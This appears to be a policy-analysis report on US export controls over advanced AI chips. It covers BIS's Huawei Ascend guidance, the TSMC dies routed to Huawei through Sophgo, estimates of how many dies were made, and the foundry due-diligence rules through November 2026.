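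Suppose a German carmaker's subsidiary in Shanghai rents computing power from a Chinese cloud provider, and the provider moves it from Nvidia chips to Ascends. The subsidiary may violate GP10 if it stays, and may violate Chinese law if it leaves and cites the US guidance. It could leave and blame the price instead, and many companies in this position would probably say as little as possible to either government.

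### What the presumption adds to a count

The guidance helps an analyst classify Ascends because BIS presumes that they are subject to the EAR. The guidance contains no information on how many there are.

An earlier use of GP10 did produce something like a count. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, BIS began publishing a list of aircraft that had flown into Russia in apparent violation of US controls. The list eventually named hundreds of individual aircraft, and anyone who serviced one risked a penalty. The Ascend list has only three model names, each of which could cover a thousand chips or a million. Airport staff outside Russia can also see a listed plane land and refuse to service it, whereas an Ascend may spend its whole working life in a data centre in Guizhou, maintained by Chinese engineers.

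Nearly 19 months after the guidance, there appears to be no public enforcement case over buying or using an Ascend, and no public application for a licence or waiver. US law keeps licence applications confidential, so BIS may have received some. A multinational with offices in China could have reason to apply, but a Chinese cloud provider has little, since it would have to tell the US government how much computing power it was buying and its own government might punish it for applying.

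The guidance may put some information about these chips in company files. Lichtenbaum advises American suppliers to find out whether their customers have the chips and to get confirmation that any use is lawful. A company that sells networking equipment could learn that a customer in Jakarta, for example, runs Ascends. But the customer has a reason to deny it, and the supplier has no general duty to report the answer to BIS. Chinese data centres that buy only from Chinese suppliers won't be asked.

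An analyst shouldn't lower an estimate of Chinese production because of the guidance, or take the lack of cases as a sign that few people use the chips.

### Malaysia as the test outside China

Malaysia was the first country to come into conflict with the guidance. On 19 May 2025, six days after BIS published it, the deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that Malaysia would deploy 3,000 of Huawei's flagship AI servers by 2026. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that "the full Chinese stack is here". Teo's office withdrew her remarks about Huawei the next day without explanation. Free Malaysia Today's *Govt not involved in local AI project with Huawei, says ministry* (2025) reported that the government then distanced itself from the project.

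The public numbers from this episode don't agree. At eight chips per server, a common arrangement, 3,000 servers would hold 24,000 Ascends. But Teo also said that the cloud service she was launching ran on eight Ascend chips, according to Developing Telecoms. A Huawei representative told Bloomberg, whose report the Taipei Times (2025) carried, that the company had not sold any Ascends in Malaysia. Both statements can be true if the eight chips came through another company. The 3,000 servers were only a plan, and counting them as deployed would have been badly wrong.

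Huawei got a second chance in September 2026, when Bloomberg reported that Malaysia was leaning towards its chips for a sovereign AI project, which would keep national data and the computers that process it under domestic control. The project's budget is 2 billion ringgit (about $494 million), and Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* names the state-linked company Telekom Malaysia as its manager. The government was looking at the 910C, one of the three chips in the BIS guidance. Stan (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*, notes that no foreign government had previously chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones openly or publicly refused to follow the US warning.

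Malaysia had not announced a supplier when Wang (2026) wrote *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* on 8 September, and no decision appears to have become public since. The number of chips the government might buy is also unknown. If it spent the whole budget on chips at an assumed $20,000 each, it would get about 25,000, less than 2% of the 1.5 million that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The purchase would matter much more as a test of US law than for the number of chips involved.

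The United States gained more leverage over Malaysia in November. Most buyers there now need a licence for advanced US chips, and BIS has said it will consider import restrictions and other penalties for countries that tolerate evasion of the new rule. The Malaysian government asked Washington for clarification and said it would notify 117 approved data centre projects of the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the country's data centre industry has attracted nearly $100 billion since 2021. With that much at stake, the government has good reason not to provoke BIS over a $494 million project. But if buying Nvidia chips now means a licence application and a wait, Huawei's chips look more attractive than they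 did in September.

### A barrier abroad or an empty claim

CM Trade Law reads the guidance as a real prohibition that applies to American and foreign companies anywhere in the world. The firm thinks a buyer could overcome the presumption in theory but would struggle to in practice. It also notes that BIS can put a foreign company on the Entity List without showing that the company broke any US law. A cloud provider in Kuala Lumpur that depends on Nvidia chips and American software would risk its whole business by buying a batch of Ascends.

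That is a good argument, but there is little evidence yet that the guidance has stopped a sale. Teo's office may have withdrawn her remarks because of the guidance, because of Sacks or because she had got the facts wrong. Foreign buyers also have other reasons to avoid Ascends, which are slower than Nvidia's best chips and have less mature software. If Huawei sells few chips abroad, that may be because Chinese customers want all it can make. A Malaysian purchase would show that the guidance can fail to stop a sale, but a refusal would be harder to interpret because the guidance might not be the reason for it.

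The sceptics are largely right inside China, where BIS has little access. The threat still has some force against multinationals, and perhaps against Chinese companies that hope to buy Nvidia's H200 under licence, since BIS could hold their use of Ascends against them. No such policy is public, though.

The guidance may make Ascends outside China harder to count. Before May 2025, a foreign government could announce how many Huawei chips it had and where they were. Now the same announcement would be evidence that it had dealt in goods that BIS presumes to be illegal.

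## Tracing dies made abroad for a hidden buyer

In 2025, TechInsights, a research firm in Ottawa, took apart several of Huawei's 910C chips and found logic dies made by TSMC. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, but in 2023 and 2024 it made dies for the Chinese designer Sophgo, and millions of them appear to have ended up with Huawei. An analyst who suspects another hidden buyer would have to work from the same kinds of evidence that exposed this one.

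### How the case came to light

Sophgo specialises in AI chips for narrow tasks such as analysing video. According to heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*, its co-founders reportedly include Micree Zhan, the head of Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency-mining machines and depends on TSMC for its chips. Sophgo was not on the Entity List at the time, so TSMC could make many kinds of chip for it without a licence.

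There is little public evidence about the orders themselves. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, puts them at about $500 million of wafers from TSMC's 7-nanometre process. In an August 2026 letter to BIS, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, gave the same figure but cited SemiAnalysis for it, so his letter does not independently confirm the amount. He also wrote that Sophgo had ordered the wafers as if they were its own products.

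In October 2024 TechInsights examined an Ascend 910B and traced its main die to N7HPC, a version of TSMC's 7-nanometre process for chips with high clock speeds. TechInsights could not tell from the silicon who had ordered the die. TSMC could find out more easily because a foundry holds the design files for everything it makes. The die matched a design that Sophgo had ordered, according to unnamed sources in *TSMC could face $1 billion or more fine from US probe*, an April 2025 Reuters story published by BusinessWorld.

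Bloomberg's *TSMC cuts off client after discovering chips sent to Huawei* reported in October that TSMC had stopped shipping to the customer around the middle of that month. TSMC also informed the US and Taiwanese governments. According to Li's *TSMC reports potential Huawei chip regulation breaches to US authorities*, it reported possible violations to US regulators twice. News of a US investigation was out by 18 October, when Fortune (2024) published TSMC's response.

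Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. It said it had given TSMC "a detailed investigation report" to prove it was not involved, but it does not appear to have published the report.

In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending AI-capable chips of the 7-nanometre generation or newer to China. In January 2025 BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List and issued the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. Sophgo's wafer orders at TSMC fell to zero that year, according to supply-chain sources cited in Chen's *Weekly news roundup* (2025).

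### Where the investigation of TSMC stands

Reuters' sources said in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. US rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions that broke them, so a $1 billion fine implies sales of at least $500 million. This agrees with SemiAnalysis's figure for the orders, but it may not be separate evidence, because SemiAnalysis mentions the $1 billion in the same passage and could have halved it to get its figure.

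BIS could base a case on either the Huawei version of the foreign direct product rule or the advanced computing rule. Only the Huawei version would require it to show that TSMC knew, or should have suspected, who the real buyer was. The 910C has a TPP of about 12,800, so each of its two dies has about 6,400, enough for the advanced computing rule to cover a sale to Sophgo. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the American think tank RAND, similarly told Reuters that TSMC should not have made this design for a company headquartered in China. BIS would have to sort the shipments by date, because the looser limits of October 2022 applied until November 2023.

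BIS usually opens such a case with a proposed charging letter, which sets out the dates and value of the alleged violations and gives the company 30 days to respond. The letter can stay private while the two sides negotiate. As of December 2026, no charging letter, settlement or penalty in the TSMC case appears to be public. SemiAnalysis wrote that TSMC "is being fined", but Moolenaar still called the penalty "potential" in August 2026.

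Other cases support Moolenaar's wording. In February 2026 the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over shipments to SMIC. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026), a law firm's note, calls this the second-highest penalty in BIS's history. The highest was the $300 million penalty BIS imposed on the disk-drive maker Seagate in 2023 for supplying Huawei, so BIS cannot have fined TSMC $1 billion before February 2026.

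TSMC disclosed the matter in its 2024 annual report. In its 2025 report, it says it is still answering the authorities' requests for information, and it does not list the case among its material legal proceedings. That omission is weak evidence that TSMC will avoid a penalty, since a $1 billion fine would be less than 2% of its 2025 profit of $55 billion and might not count as material. BIS generally has five years from a violation to bring a civil case, so it could still act on the 2023 shipments in 2028.

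### What is established and what is alleged

| Claim | Public basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC made the dies in the Ascends that TechInsights examined | TechInsights' teardowns | Established |
| TSMC told the US and Taiwanese governments | TSMC's annual reports | Established |
| The die matches a design that Sophgo ordered | Unnamed people who spoke to Reuters | Probable |
| Sophgo ordered the dies on Huawei's behalf | Statements by US politicians, press reports | Alleged; Sophgo denies it |
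| How the dies passed from Sophgo to Huawei | None | Unknown |

In its annual reports, TSMC names neither Sophgo nor Huawei, and mentions only one type of chip that "might have been diverted to a restricted entity" or built into that entity's product. BIS's listing of Sophgo adds some weight to the allegation, but BIS needs only reasonable cause to believe that a company threatens US interests, and can list it without first proving the case in court.

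Nobody has published an invoice, contract or shipping document that connects Sophgo to Huawei. Moolenaar calls Sophgo a front company, but it might instead have sold the dies to another firm that resold them, with or without Sophgo's knowledge. The difference matters less for a count than it would in court, though if the dies passed through several companies, some might not have reached Huawei.

### What investigators can learn from a teardown

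In a teardown, a laboratory opens the package, strips the layers off the die and looks at cross-sections under an electron microscope. TSMC and SMIC both have 7-nanometre processes, but the dimensions of their transistors and wiring differ enough for specialists to tell which company made a die. The circuit layout also identifies the design, so the laboratory can check whether two dies have the same design.

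It is harder to establish when a foundry made a die. The process and design give an earliest plausible date, and the day the laboratory obtained the chip gives a latest one. For the 910B, the process and design were enough to dismiss one innocent explanation, that Huawei was using up dies TSMC had lawfully made for the original Ascend 910 until September 2020. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* says TSMC made the original on a different process, N7+. The original die was also much smaller, at 456 square millimetres against about 665 for the 910B.

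The date on a package does not reliably show when the die inside was made. Huawei kept a die bank, a stock of finished dies to package later, so a chip that it assembled in 2025 could contain a die from 2023. The packaging may also come from a different country than the die. TechInsights found that the 910B's packaging closely resembled TSMC's CoWoS method but suspected that it was a Chinese copy.

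TechInsights (2025) did the same for the 910C the following year, announcing in August that it had finished its first analyses. In October Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that the firm had found TSMC dies in multiple samples, along with HBM2E, an older generation of HBM. The memory came from Samsung in one sample and SK Hynix in another, so a single teardown would have revealed only one of the two suppliers.

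These results also settled a disagreement among specialists about the 910C. According to Bloomberg, Huawei makes the chip by packaging two 910B dies together. Tom's Hardware had written that it had a single logic die and no connection to TSMC.

TSMC replied that the dies appeared to be the ones TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that it had stopped making them then. This is plausible and fits Sophgo's lack of orders in 2025. Still, a die of the same design from a later batch would look much the same under a microscope, so the teardown by itself doesn't prove that production stopped.

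A laboratory also can't work out from a few chips how many exist, or reliably estimate each foundry's share. SemiAnalysis wrote in 2025 that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained 910Bs and 910Cs, and that every one contained TSMC dies. But even if 45% of all Ascends had SMIC dies, there would be about a 5% chance that five chips chosen at random would all contain only TSMC dies (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The real samples were not random, because laboratories take what they can get, and several chips from one seller may come from the same batch.

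Samples may become harder to get because in October 2025 China put TechInsights on its unreliable entity list, barring Chinese companies and individuals from dealing with it.

### Counting the dies

#### Dies per wafer

The money that Sophgo reportedly spent gives a rough check on the number of dies. An analyst first needs to know how many dies fit on a wafer. A common approximation is:

dies per wafer ≈ π(d/2)² / S − πd / √(2S)

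Here *d* is the wafer's diameter in millimetres and *S* is the die's area in square millimetres. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area. The second subtracts the dies that the round edge cuts off.

For a 665-square-millimetre die on a standard 300-millimetre wafer, the first term is 70,686 / 665, or about 106, and the second is 942 / 36.5, or about 26, which leaves about 80 dies per wafer. The formula leaves out the narrow gaps between dies and the unusable rim of the wafer, which together would reduce the total to about 76.

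#### From money to dies

If TSMC charged $10,000 per wafer, $500 million bought 50,000 wafers. At 80 dies per wafer, that makes 4 million dies before subtracting defective ones. The wafer price is an assumption, since TSMC does not publish its prices, which vary by customer and volume.

The share of usable dies is also uncertain. Dies this large often have defects, but AI chips contain many identical cores, and Huawei can switch off a few bad ones and sell the rest. Tom's Hardware reports that most Ascends leave the factory with some parts disabled. The table therefore gives the number of usable dies, in millions, for three different shares:

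| Price per wafer | Dies before defects | 50% usable | 70% usable | 90% usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| $10,000 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| $12,000 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| $14,000 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The result is very sensitive to both assumptions. But if the $500 million is roughly right, a total of a few hundred thousand dies looks far too low, and 10 million looks far too high.

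#### The published figures

CSIS reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei had all of them. In the passage, which Tom's Hardware quotes, CSIS attributes the figure to government officials and adds "if true". The officials may have had very good information, because TSMC had been giving documents to the US government for about five months. But "more than 2 million" is a minimum that fits 2.1 million as well as 2.9 million.

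In April 2025, Reuters published Heim's figure of nearly 3 million dies that matched Sophgo's design and had probably gone to Huawei. Reuters did not explain in the story how he arrived at it. In the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put the number at more than 2.9 million. They present it as the firm's own data and do not show a calculation.

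At $10,000 per wafer, $500 million would buy enough wafers for 4 million dies. If 2.9 million of those were usable, the yield would be about 72%, which is reasonable for a mature process. But SemiAnalysis supplied both the spending and the number of dies, so the plausible yield mostly shows that its figures are consistent with each other. The 2.9 million may also include defective dies, in which case either the wafers cost nearly $14,000 each or Sophgo spent less than $500 million.

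The best central estimate seems to be 2.9 million dies, with 2 million as a low case. Two published estimates are close to 2.9 million, and both CSIS's minimum and the calculation from spending are compatible with it. The total could be somewhat above 3 million, because Reuters' sources spoke of a penalty of $1 billion "or more", but no public estimate supports a much higher number.

Each of these figures covers only the dies that TSMC made for one customer. Moolenaar wrote that TSMC had cut ties with other firms over similar concerns. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei also used shell companies to get network switch chips and a data-centre processor, the Kunpeng 930, from TSMC. Those are not AI chips, so they don't belong in a count of Ascends, but getting them from TSMC would free capacity at SMIC for Ascend dies. TSMC maintains that it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September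 2020, but given the teardowns, that can only be true of sales that TSMC knew were for Huawei.

#### From dies to chips

CSIS's figure of two million is for logic dies acquired by Huawei, which the Tom's Hardware headline calls "AI chips". Each 910C uses two dies, so two million would make at most 1 million 910Cs, and 2.9 million would make at most 1.45 million.

Packaging reduces the total further. CSIS's industry sources said that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging. (TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025) misreports this as 75% of the processors having completed packaging, which would mean that the rest were still to come.) With two dies per 910C and a 75% survival rate, 2 million usable dies would make about 750,000 working 910Cs, and 2.9 million would make about 1.1 million. Huawei also used some of the dies singly in 910Bs,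 so the real number of packages is probably higher and their average computing power lower.

A 910C has about four-fifths of an H100's total processing performance (TPP). If Huawei turned all the dies into 910Cs, the stock would be equivalent to between 600,000 and 900,000 H100s. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek estimates that a 910C delivers 60% of an H100's performance, which would lower the range to between 450,000 and 650,000.

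### Why no licence file showed these dies

There is no sign that TSMC applied for a licence for these dies. It had no reason to apply if it believed that they fell below the limits for AI chips and that the company using them was not on the Entity List. Even if TSMC had applied, it would have named Sophgo as the customer and repeated what Sophgo had told it about the chip. BIS would then have had a fairly accurate record of the wafers but the wrong name for the buyer.

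TSMC's records in Taiwan would have shown how many wafers it made for Sophgo, when they left and where it sent them. The US government may well have had an almost exact count of the dies since late 2024, while outside analysts still disagree over whether the number is closer to 2 million or 3 million.

Those books also contained warning signs. One was the die, which was nearly four-fifths of the largest size a foundry can make and, according to Heim, clearly for AI. A die that large was an unusual order from a company that specialised in video analysis. TSMC says in its 2025 annual report that foundries may not be able to check a chip's performance independently. That is partly fair, because speed depends on details that the customer supplies, but TSMC could measure the die's area exactly.

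The order was harder for TSMC to notice than its size suggests. Fifty thousand wafers would be about 0.4% of the 12.9 million that TSMC shipped in 2024, and in 2025 it made more than 12,000 products for 534 customers. But half a billion dollars was a very large purchase for Sophgo, and TSMC could have asked which Sophgo products used the dies and who was buying them. Sophgo's link to Bitmain may have made the question seem less urgent, because Bitmain relied heavily on TSMC and had a lot to lose by helping Huawei.

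The destination of the dies was another clue. Chinese firms appear to have packaged them, and TSMC could have asked which firm would do this and for whom. *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters story from 20 November, reports that new TSMC guidance requires closer checks on customers' locations, parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through intermediaries outside China.

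Analysts without access to TSMC's books had much less evidence. Huawei was selling a lot of Ascends while SMIC struggled to make them, but sales figures alone could not have shown that Huawei had a second foundry. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs. CSIS put SMIC's 7-nanometre capacity at 20,000 wafers a month, with about 20% of dies usable. At 80 dies per wafer, SMIC could have made 507,000 good dies from about 32,000 wafers, less than two months of that capacity.

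## Using foundry checks as a record of new dies

TSMC knew how many wafers it had made for Sophgo, but the US government appears to have got those numbers only after TechInsights opened a finished chip. BIS wrote the Foundry Due Diligence Rule so that foundries would check such orders before shipping them. Foundries have had to follow the rule since 31 January 2025, and it also makes them report some sales. Those reports could give the United States its first regular data on advanced dies that foundries abroad make for other companies. But from May 2025 BIS declined to enforce the licence requirement behind the rule, and the rule that replaced it in November 2026 covers fewer countries.

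### Which dies the rule covers

BIS had already tried a simpler check in October 2023, when it told foundries to treat an order as suspicious if the product would contain HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. By January 2025 it had decided that this check was too weak, for reasons it gives in the Federal Register. A chip can exceed the 3A090 limits with fewer than 50 billion transistors. A customer can also order a die just below the threshold and pay another company to package it into something more powerful. Foundries struggled to verify what customers told them, because contracts could forbid foundries to analyse a design file and a chip's performance is hard to work out from the file.

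The new rule puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. It presumes that a logic die shipped by a foundry or packaging company is a data-centre AI chip in category 3A090 if the die was made at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, or if it has non-planar transistors, which stand up from the silicon instead of lying flat. A foundry knows its own process, so the customer can't mislead it about whether the presumption applies.

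The presumption covers a great many harmless chips, including the main processor in almost any recent smartphone. BIS expected the rule to produce only about 375 extra licence applications a year, so it must have assumed that foundries would overcome the presumption for nearly all of these chips.

### How a foundry overcomes the presumption

The presumption no longer applies if an "approved" or "authorised" designer gives the foundry a datasheet or other statement showing that the chip is below the 3A090 limits. The US government has vetted the approved designers and lists them by name. The original list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek. Any company can apply to join unless it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Applicants must describe their chips and owners and agree to visits by US officials.

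Authorised designers don't need individual vetting at first. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or in a specified group of countries, mostly US allies, have no Chinese parent, and agree to give the foundry the information it must report to BIS. Sophgo could not have qualified for either status because it is Chinese.

The alternative is to count transistors in the finished package. Either the foundry must package the die itself, outside China and the other embargoed countries, or one of 24 approved packaging companies must do so. Whoever packages it must then state that the package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

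The count is an approximation:

transistors in package ≈ sum over advanced logic dies of (transistors per mm² × die area)

The density is the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. The rule adds up all the advanced logic dies in a package, so a designer can't get under the limit by splitting one large die into two.

The die that Sophgo ordered shows why BIS lowered the threshold. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC also made on a 7-nanometre process, has about 54 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres, or roughly 66 million per square millimetre. At that density, Sophgo's 665-square-millimetre die would have about 44 billion transistors, which is below the old warning level of 50 billion but well above the new limit of 30 billion.

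An advanced AI chip could pass the new test, though BIS considers a chip that passes "very unlikely" to be one. If a designer shrank the Sophgo die to 440 square millimetres, it would have about 29 billion transistors and a TPP of about 4,200, or nearly 10 per square millimetre. That performance density would still put it in 3A090, so it would legally need a licence to go to China. The foundry could easily miss this because the chip had passed the transistor test.

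### What foundries report

Under 15 CFR 743.9, a foundry must report to BIS every quarter on the dies it makes for authorised designers if the dies fall under 3A090 or the rule presumes that they do. The foundry must name the designer and the product and give the quantity sold that quarter. It must include a model number only if it knows it.

The foundry also submits a vetting form with 21 yes-or-no questions for each authorised designer. Some concern whether the company is what it claims to be, such as whether it lacks a website or whether public records contradict its description of its business. Others concern whether the order is too large for a company of that size, whether the stated use fits its business, and whether it is paying too much. The foundry must explain how it resolved each "yes", and before shipping it must investigate any it can't explain. Several of these questions would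 have raised doubts about Sophgo.

The first reports were due by 31 May 2025, and the most recent by 30 November 2026. If foundries have complied, BIS now has seven sets of figures, none of which appears to be public.

The reports could be very useful because they count dies before anyone packages or resells them. For example, they might show that a small designer in Taiwan bought 400,000 dies in a year, while its accounts suggest it sold 100,000 chips. The other 300,000 might be defective or held in a die bank, but within months BIS would have a reason to ask about them. Few foundries can make such dies, so BIS would need reports from only a handful of companies.

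#### What the reports leave out

The largest omission is the dies made for approved designers, which foundries don't have to report. These designers include Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Google's parent Alphabet, whose designs account for most of the world's AI computing power. BIS reserved the right to require reports on them later. For now, analysts have to estimate their production from company accounts and other sources.

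Foundries also don't report dies from a designer that was neither approved nor authorised if the foundry cleared them by counting transistors. A hidden buyer might well prefer that route because the designer doesn't have to fill in a form.

Even for authorised designers, the regulation does not require foundries to report a chip's TPP, the company that will package it or the final customer. Its wording on quantities is also ambiguous. The explanation that BIS published with the rule describes reporting the quantity of all dies "specified or presumed to be specified" in 3A090, but the regulation itself requires the quantity of those "classified" there. A foundry could read "classified" as excluding dies that a designer had declared to be below the limits, and its reports would then omit any dies that had been falsely declared.

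The reports will also cover fewer companies over time. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the end of designers' automatic authorised status from 13 April 2026 to 31 December 2026. After that, a designer has authorised status only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days from its application. Unless BIS grants another extension, most designers now in the reports will drop out by the end of June 2027, either because BIS has approved them or because they have lost their status. BIS will then know more about who the designers are but get fewer regular figures on what they buy.

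The reports also don't cover SMIC's production for Huawei. SMIC would have little reason to file one, and a Chinese designer can't be authorised anyway.

### The licence requirement that BIS did not enforce

The presumption only determines how a foundry must classify a die, and whether the foundry then needs a licence depends on other parts of the EAR. Covington, a law firm, explains that BIS issued the foundry rule together with the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence for 3A090 chips going anywhere in the world. Under the two rules, a foundry that couldn't overcome the presumption had to apply for a licence or find an exception, even if the customer was in a friendly country.

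On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The foundry rule remained in place, but the licensing consequences of its presumption were no longer clear. If a designer in Singapore ordered a die that looked like an AI chip, the foundry had to presume that it was one but might conclude that it needed no licence.

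#### GAO and the BIS guidance

GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a 12 May decision by Congress's audit agency, found that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect until BIS formally repealed it. It also found that BIS's announcement was itself a rule, which BIS should have submitted to Congress. The Commerce Department had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion. The decision was not about foundries, but it implies that a foundry that shipped without a licence was relying on BIS's restraint and not on a change in the law.

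On 31 May, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) addressed a related doubt by confirming that the licence requirement for Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries still applied. Companies had asked whether BIS had stopped enforcing this requirement too, because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved it to a different section of the EAR (Holland & Knight, 2026). According to CM Trade Law, BIS's promise not to enforce the rule covered only licence requirements based on a chip's destination, in deals with no Chinese-headquartered party.

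That answer helps only if the foundry knows who owns its customer. A front company in Singapore would hide its Chinese parent, so the foundry would see a Singaporean buyer and no enforced requirement to apply for a licence.

BIS published answers to frequently asked questions on 17 June, but they didn't address this problem either. In a letter of 17 July published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, pointed out that BIS had first uploaded the answers under the file name "fdd-faqs-06-17-26". FDD is the usual abbreviation for the foundry rule. BIS later changed the name to "May-31-FAQ". Warren also cited a Politico report from 23 June headlined "Commerce nixed tighter China guidance for chipmakers". The original file name and the headline suggest that BIS considered clarifying the foundry rule and decided not to, but its reasons are not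 public.

#### What BIS and its critics argued

As far as BIS stated a position, it was that existing law already prohibited the dangerous sales. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July 2026 that a manufacturer would violate US controls if it supplied advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company. This is correct, but the foundry rule exists because a foundry may not recognise a front company. Warren wrote that Kessler had not confirmed whether BIS was enforcing the worldwide requirement for foundries.

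Warren went further and wrote that BIS had recreated "the very circumstances" that let Huawei obtain its dies. That is too strong, because Sophgo was openly Chinese and a foundry that applied the presumption would have needed a licence to supply it throughout this period. The danger was that a company outside China would hide its Chinese owner.

Moolenaar, a Republican, raised a similar problem in the House Select Committee on China's letter of 6 August. He worried that foundries could decide the foundry rule had lapsed along with the AI Diffusion Rule, or later use the confusion as a defence. He asked BIS either to confirm that the worldwide requirement still applied to foundries or to write a separate requirement for them.

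#### Evidence that foundries kept checking

Moolenaar also wrote that, to his committee's knowledge, foundries including TSMC had followed the rule since it took effect. He had no obvious reason to say this if he doubted it, because evidence that they had stopped following it would have strengthened his case.

BIS also acted as if the rule still applied. In April 2026 it extended the deadline for designers, saying that they needed more time to apply and that it needed more time to process their applications. It expected the extension to lead to about 20 more approved designers. The notice even cited the worldwide licence requirement that BIS had promised not to enforce. TSMC had its own reason to be careful, because it was under investigation over the Sophgo dies and needed to avoid a second case.

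All of this evidence is indirect. Warren asked BIS for every quarterly report and vetting form by 7 August, and Moolenaar asked for a briefing by 31 August on any diversion that resulted from foundries not following the rule. No response to either request appears to be public. An analyst who obtained the reports would therefore need to ask each foundry whether it kept filing after May 2025 before treating a fall in the reported numbers as a fall in production.

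### The rule of November 2026

BIS replaced the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. BIS says in its press release (BIS, 2026) that the new rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, although BIS normally writes its own rules. The new rule uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, following an executive order. The rule took effect on publication, but companies can comment until 19 January 2027 and BIS could still revise it.

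#### Fewer ways to overcome the presumption

The new rule keeps the presumption but gives designers in countries where advanced AI chips need a licence fewer ways to overcome it. According to Morrison Foerster, the change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorised, and the remaining routes depend on the location of the designer or its ultimate parent's headquarters. Those designers could previously use only the routes based on packaging and transistor counts, so the change must restrict those.

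This would make it harder to sell the shrunken Sophgo die. Under the 2025 version, TSMC could have packaged the die for a Chinese designer and cleared it by stating that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Now TSMC would probably need a licence.

BIS says the change gives the US government "critical oversight" of companies in certain countries whose advanced chips are made elsewhere. The change also affects designers of chips that have nothing to do with AI. For example, a Malaysian company that designs a 12-nanometre camera chip may have to apply for approved status or ask its foundry to seek a licence. This is a real burden, but BIS would learn from either application about a designer that might not have appeared in any US record before.

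#### Licences for five more countries

The new rule replaces the worldwide licence requirement with one that applies only to listed destinations. It restores the earlier requirements for countries under US arms embargoes and for others that raise national security or missile proliferation concerns. It also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

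The new rule affects dies as well as finished chips. If a designer in Singapore orders a die and the foundry can't overcome the presumption, the foundry now needs a licence, even if it doesn't suspect a Chinese owner. Warren had named Singapore and Malaysia as possible routes for diversion, and the rule now covers orders from both.

The exemption for US companies would let TSMC send AI dies to a US company's packaging plant in Malaysia without a licence, but BIS would get a report. For packaging plants with other owners, BIS has kept a licence exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing. As Covington described it in 2025, a company using the exception must record how many controlled items enter and leave its plant, and update the figures at least every six months. Those records stay with the company, but an inspector could use them to compare the dies that went in with the chips that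 came out.

#### Data centres and their suppliers

The rule's other main change concerns remote access. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley, traces BIS's old position to 2009 advice that renting out computing power over the internet was not subject to the EAR. A Chinese company could therefore lawfully rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy. The new licence requirement for data centres now applies to such rentals above a total of 12 million TPP. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for social media users.

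An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading chips over several linked data centres, because the limit applies to their combined computing power. BIS also expects foundries complying with this control to investigate whether their customers have direct or indirect Chinese owners, which gives foundries a second reason to check who is behind an order.

#### The gap that remains

The new rule is weaker in one important way than the two January 2025 rules combined. The presumption no longer seems to lead to a licence application in countries that are not on the list, such as Germany or Japan. A foundry may have to presume that a German customer's die is an AI chip, but it can still ship the die to Germany unless it knows that the customer's parent is Chinese. BIS's summary of the rule does not mention the separate worldwide requirement for foundries that Moolenaar had suggested.

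This could also weaken the quarterly reports. Designers in allied countries had agreed to share information partly to avoid a licence requirement. If their dies need no licence anyway, some may not seek authorised status, and foundries would then have nothing to report about them. Many will probably still seek it, because the exception for packaging plants covers AI dies only if an approved or authorised company designed them.

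### The Sophgo order at three dates

Suppose Sophgo places the same order with TSMC in early 2024, mid-2025 and December 2026. Each time, it asks for bare 7-nanometre dies of 665 square millimetres, describes them as modest video chips, and arranges for a Chinese company to package them. The example leaves out Sophgo's Entity List entry, which would have stopped the later orders, and the Commerce Department's November 2024 order to TSMC.

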